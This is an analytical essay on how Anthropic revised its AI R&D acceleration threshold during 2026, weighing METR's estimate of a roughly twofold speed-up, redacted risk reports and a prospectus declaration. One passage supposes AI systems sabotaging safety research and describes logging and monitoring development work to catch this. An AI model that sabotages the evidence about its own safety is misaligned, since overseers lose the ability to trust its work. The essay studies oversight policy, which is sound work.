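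In this example, the offset can hide at most 10 points of AI's contribution, because human-driven progress can't fall below zero. Any growth beyond that shows up in the total. Anthropic's argument works if AI's contribution levels off. If AI settled at 8 points a year and people at 2, progress would stay at 10 indefinitely. So whether steady progress is reassuring depends on whether AI's contribution is still growing, which the total alone doesn't show.

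The argument also covers only one of the dangers this threshold addresses, which is that abilities will arrive too fast for society to cope. Steady progress doesn't make that danger worse. But at this threshold Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for sabotage, because AI systems may by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety. The danger of sabotage depends on how much of the work AI does, and in the third year of the example AI already does most of it. Anthropic could have kept a lower threshold for AI's share of the work and used the July test for runaway acceleration.

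### What Anthropic knew in July

The changelog gives internal discussion as the reason for the July change and cites no data. There was some public evidence about current models, however. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. On the day the new wording took effect, METR published a note in which Kwa (2026) argued that this increase meant coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked the note's mathematics.

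Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic could have been far from the threshold, because doubling researchers' output does not double progress. In Cotra's simple model, labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so labour has to speed up fourfold to double the rate at which methods improve. Overall progress also depends on larger training runs. She estimates that doubling overall progress would at first take four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas are gone.

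Under the same model, if better methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, doubling researchers' output speeds up overall progress by only about 20% to 30%. The figure for merged code was therefore not strong evidence that Anthropic had crossed either the April or the July threshold.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In one of Anthropic's system cards, heavy users of the model reported a median doubling of their productivity, but a forum post by wunan quotes someone who suspected that the figure was inflated. Cotra mentions more recent informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold speed-up. This fits her estimate of the speed-up now needed to double progress, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

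Anthropic had better evidence than it published. Its August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the rewording. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

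METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given how uncertain the estimate is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

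The July revision had also reduced the number of employees who could compare the two versions and notice such a gap. Anthropic used to promise the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees. Its explanation, that some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company, is reasonable.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

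METR published the review on 5 November 2026, together with its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company from 12 August, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

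METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

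When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean the real acceleration is smaller than it looks, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to METR, there was also no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

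These findings support some parts of the threshold better than others. Outsiders can examine the estimate that progress has nearly doubled, but not most of the case that AI caused it, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern for a company calling for a slower pace. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

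The result also depends on which models one counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration visible. The estimates also rose quickly, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, to about 1.7 in a later card and then 1.9. The threshold does not specify an index or whether unreleased models count, so a developer could have reached either answer.

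Taken at face value, METR's main estimate and interval imply a roughly 40% chance that progress had at least doubled. Under the earlier rule, a developer that thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance passes 5%. By that standard, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed by August, when it privately thought a doubling was plausible. It had added safeguards under similar uncertainty when it released Opus 4 in May 2025.

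### The declaration in a securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked on its assessment. The company said in an early November amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. Cotra concluded on 6 November, from METR's report and the policy's wording, that Anthropic had already crossed it, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

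On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, a day after the Mythos 5.2 system card had tentatively placed the company's newest model below it. Anthropic could do so because, in the filing Zinner quotes, it relied on its general pace and on what it expected future models to do, not on anything current models had shown.

The policy allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast. The March 2025 version counted projected as well as observed acceleration, and the April and July versions kept an equivalent phrase. The threshold was meant to give warning, so waiting until a released model had visibly doubled the pace would have defeated its purpose.

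The filing gives the declaration some credibility, because investors can sue a company that omits important facts from a prospectus, which is a stronger reason for candour than a voluntary safety policy provides. But the declaration may also have appealed to investors, since it implied that Anthropic's models were speeding up its own research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company had invited METR in as it prepared for its stock market debut. METR's report would also have made a denial awkward. So the declaration was not simply an admission against Anthropic's interests.

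### Clarification or postponement?

One reading is that Anthropic was clarifying a vague idea. The first two versions counted a doubling of progress whatever its cause. In 2026 Anthropic began asking whether AI was responsible, and addressed the case of steady progress. It kept the factor of 2 throughout, and in April it added another way to cross the threshold. It then declared the threshold met within months, although a company determined to avoid that could have cited METR's estimate of 1.4 or the Mythos 5.2 system card.

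The other reading is that Anthropic postponed an unwelcome finding. It removed the lower level when it could no longer easily show that its models fell below that level, and it stopped treating a threshold as crossed when it was unsure. In July it made the remaining test harder to meet, a week before the cut-off date for a report in which one of its own indicators stood at 1.97. Anthropic has clearly loosened the threshold twice since creating it and has never clearly tightened it.

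The changes had little independent support. The original doubling test was based on a calculation, but for the three changes of 2026 Anthropic cited no trial, incident or outside finding that showed the old wording was wrong. METR provided valuable evidence about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but didn't assess where the threshold should be.

In July Anthropic addressed the risk of a false alarm, in which the threshold counts as crossed even though progress is steady, but not the opposite risk, that a slowdown in human-driven research hides AI's growing contribution. Anthropic should have raised both when it discussed steady progress.

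The timing is harder to judge. The July change may have made no difference, because the April test also required a doubling, and Anthropic's central estimate was below that. If the change did delay the finding, the delay was about four months, and METR was inside the company for most of that time. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its estimate of B, the rate of progress without AI, and saying how it would have rated its July models under the April wording.

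The February change is better described as a postponement. Anthropic never showed that the lower level was mistaken, and the later declaration did not restore it. The April change was mostly a real clarification. Anthropic had a coherent reason for the July change, but that reason justified at most a separate test for runaway acceleration. Anthropic instead used it to narrow its only remaining research threshold.
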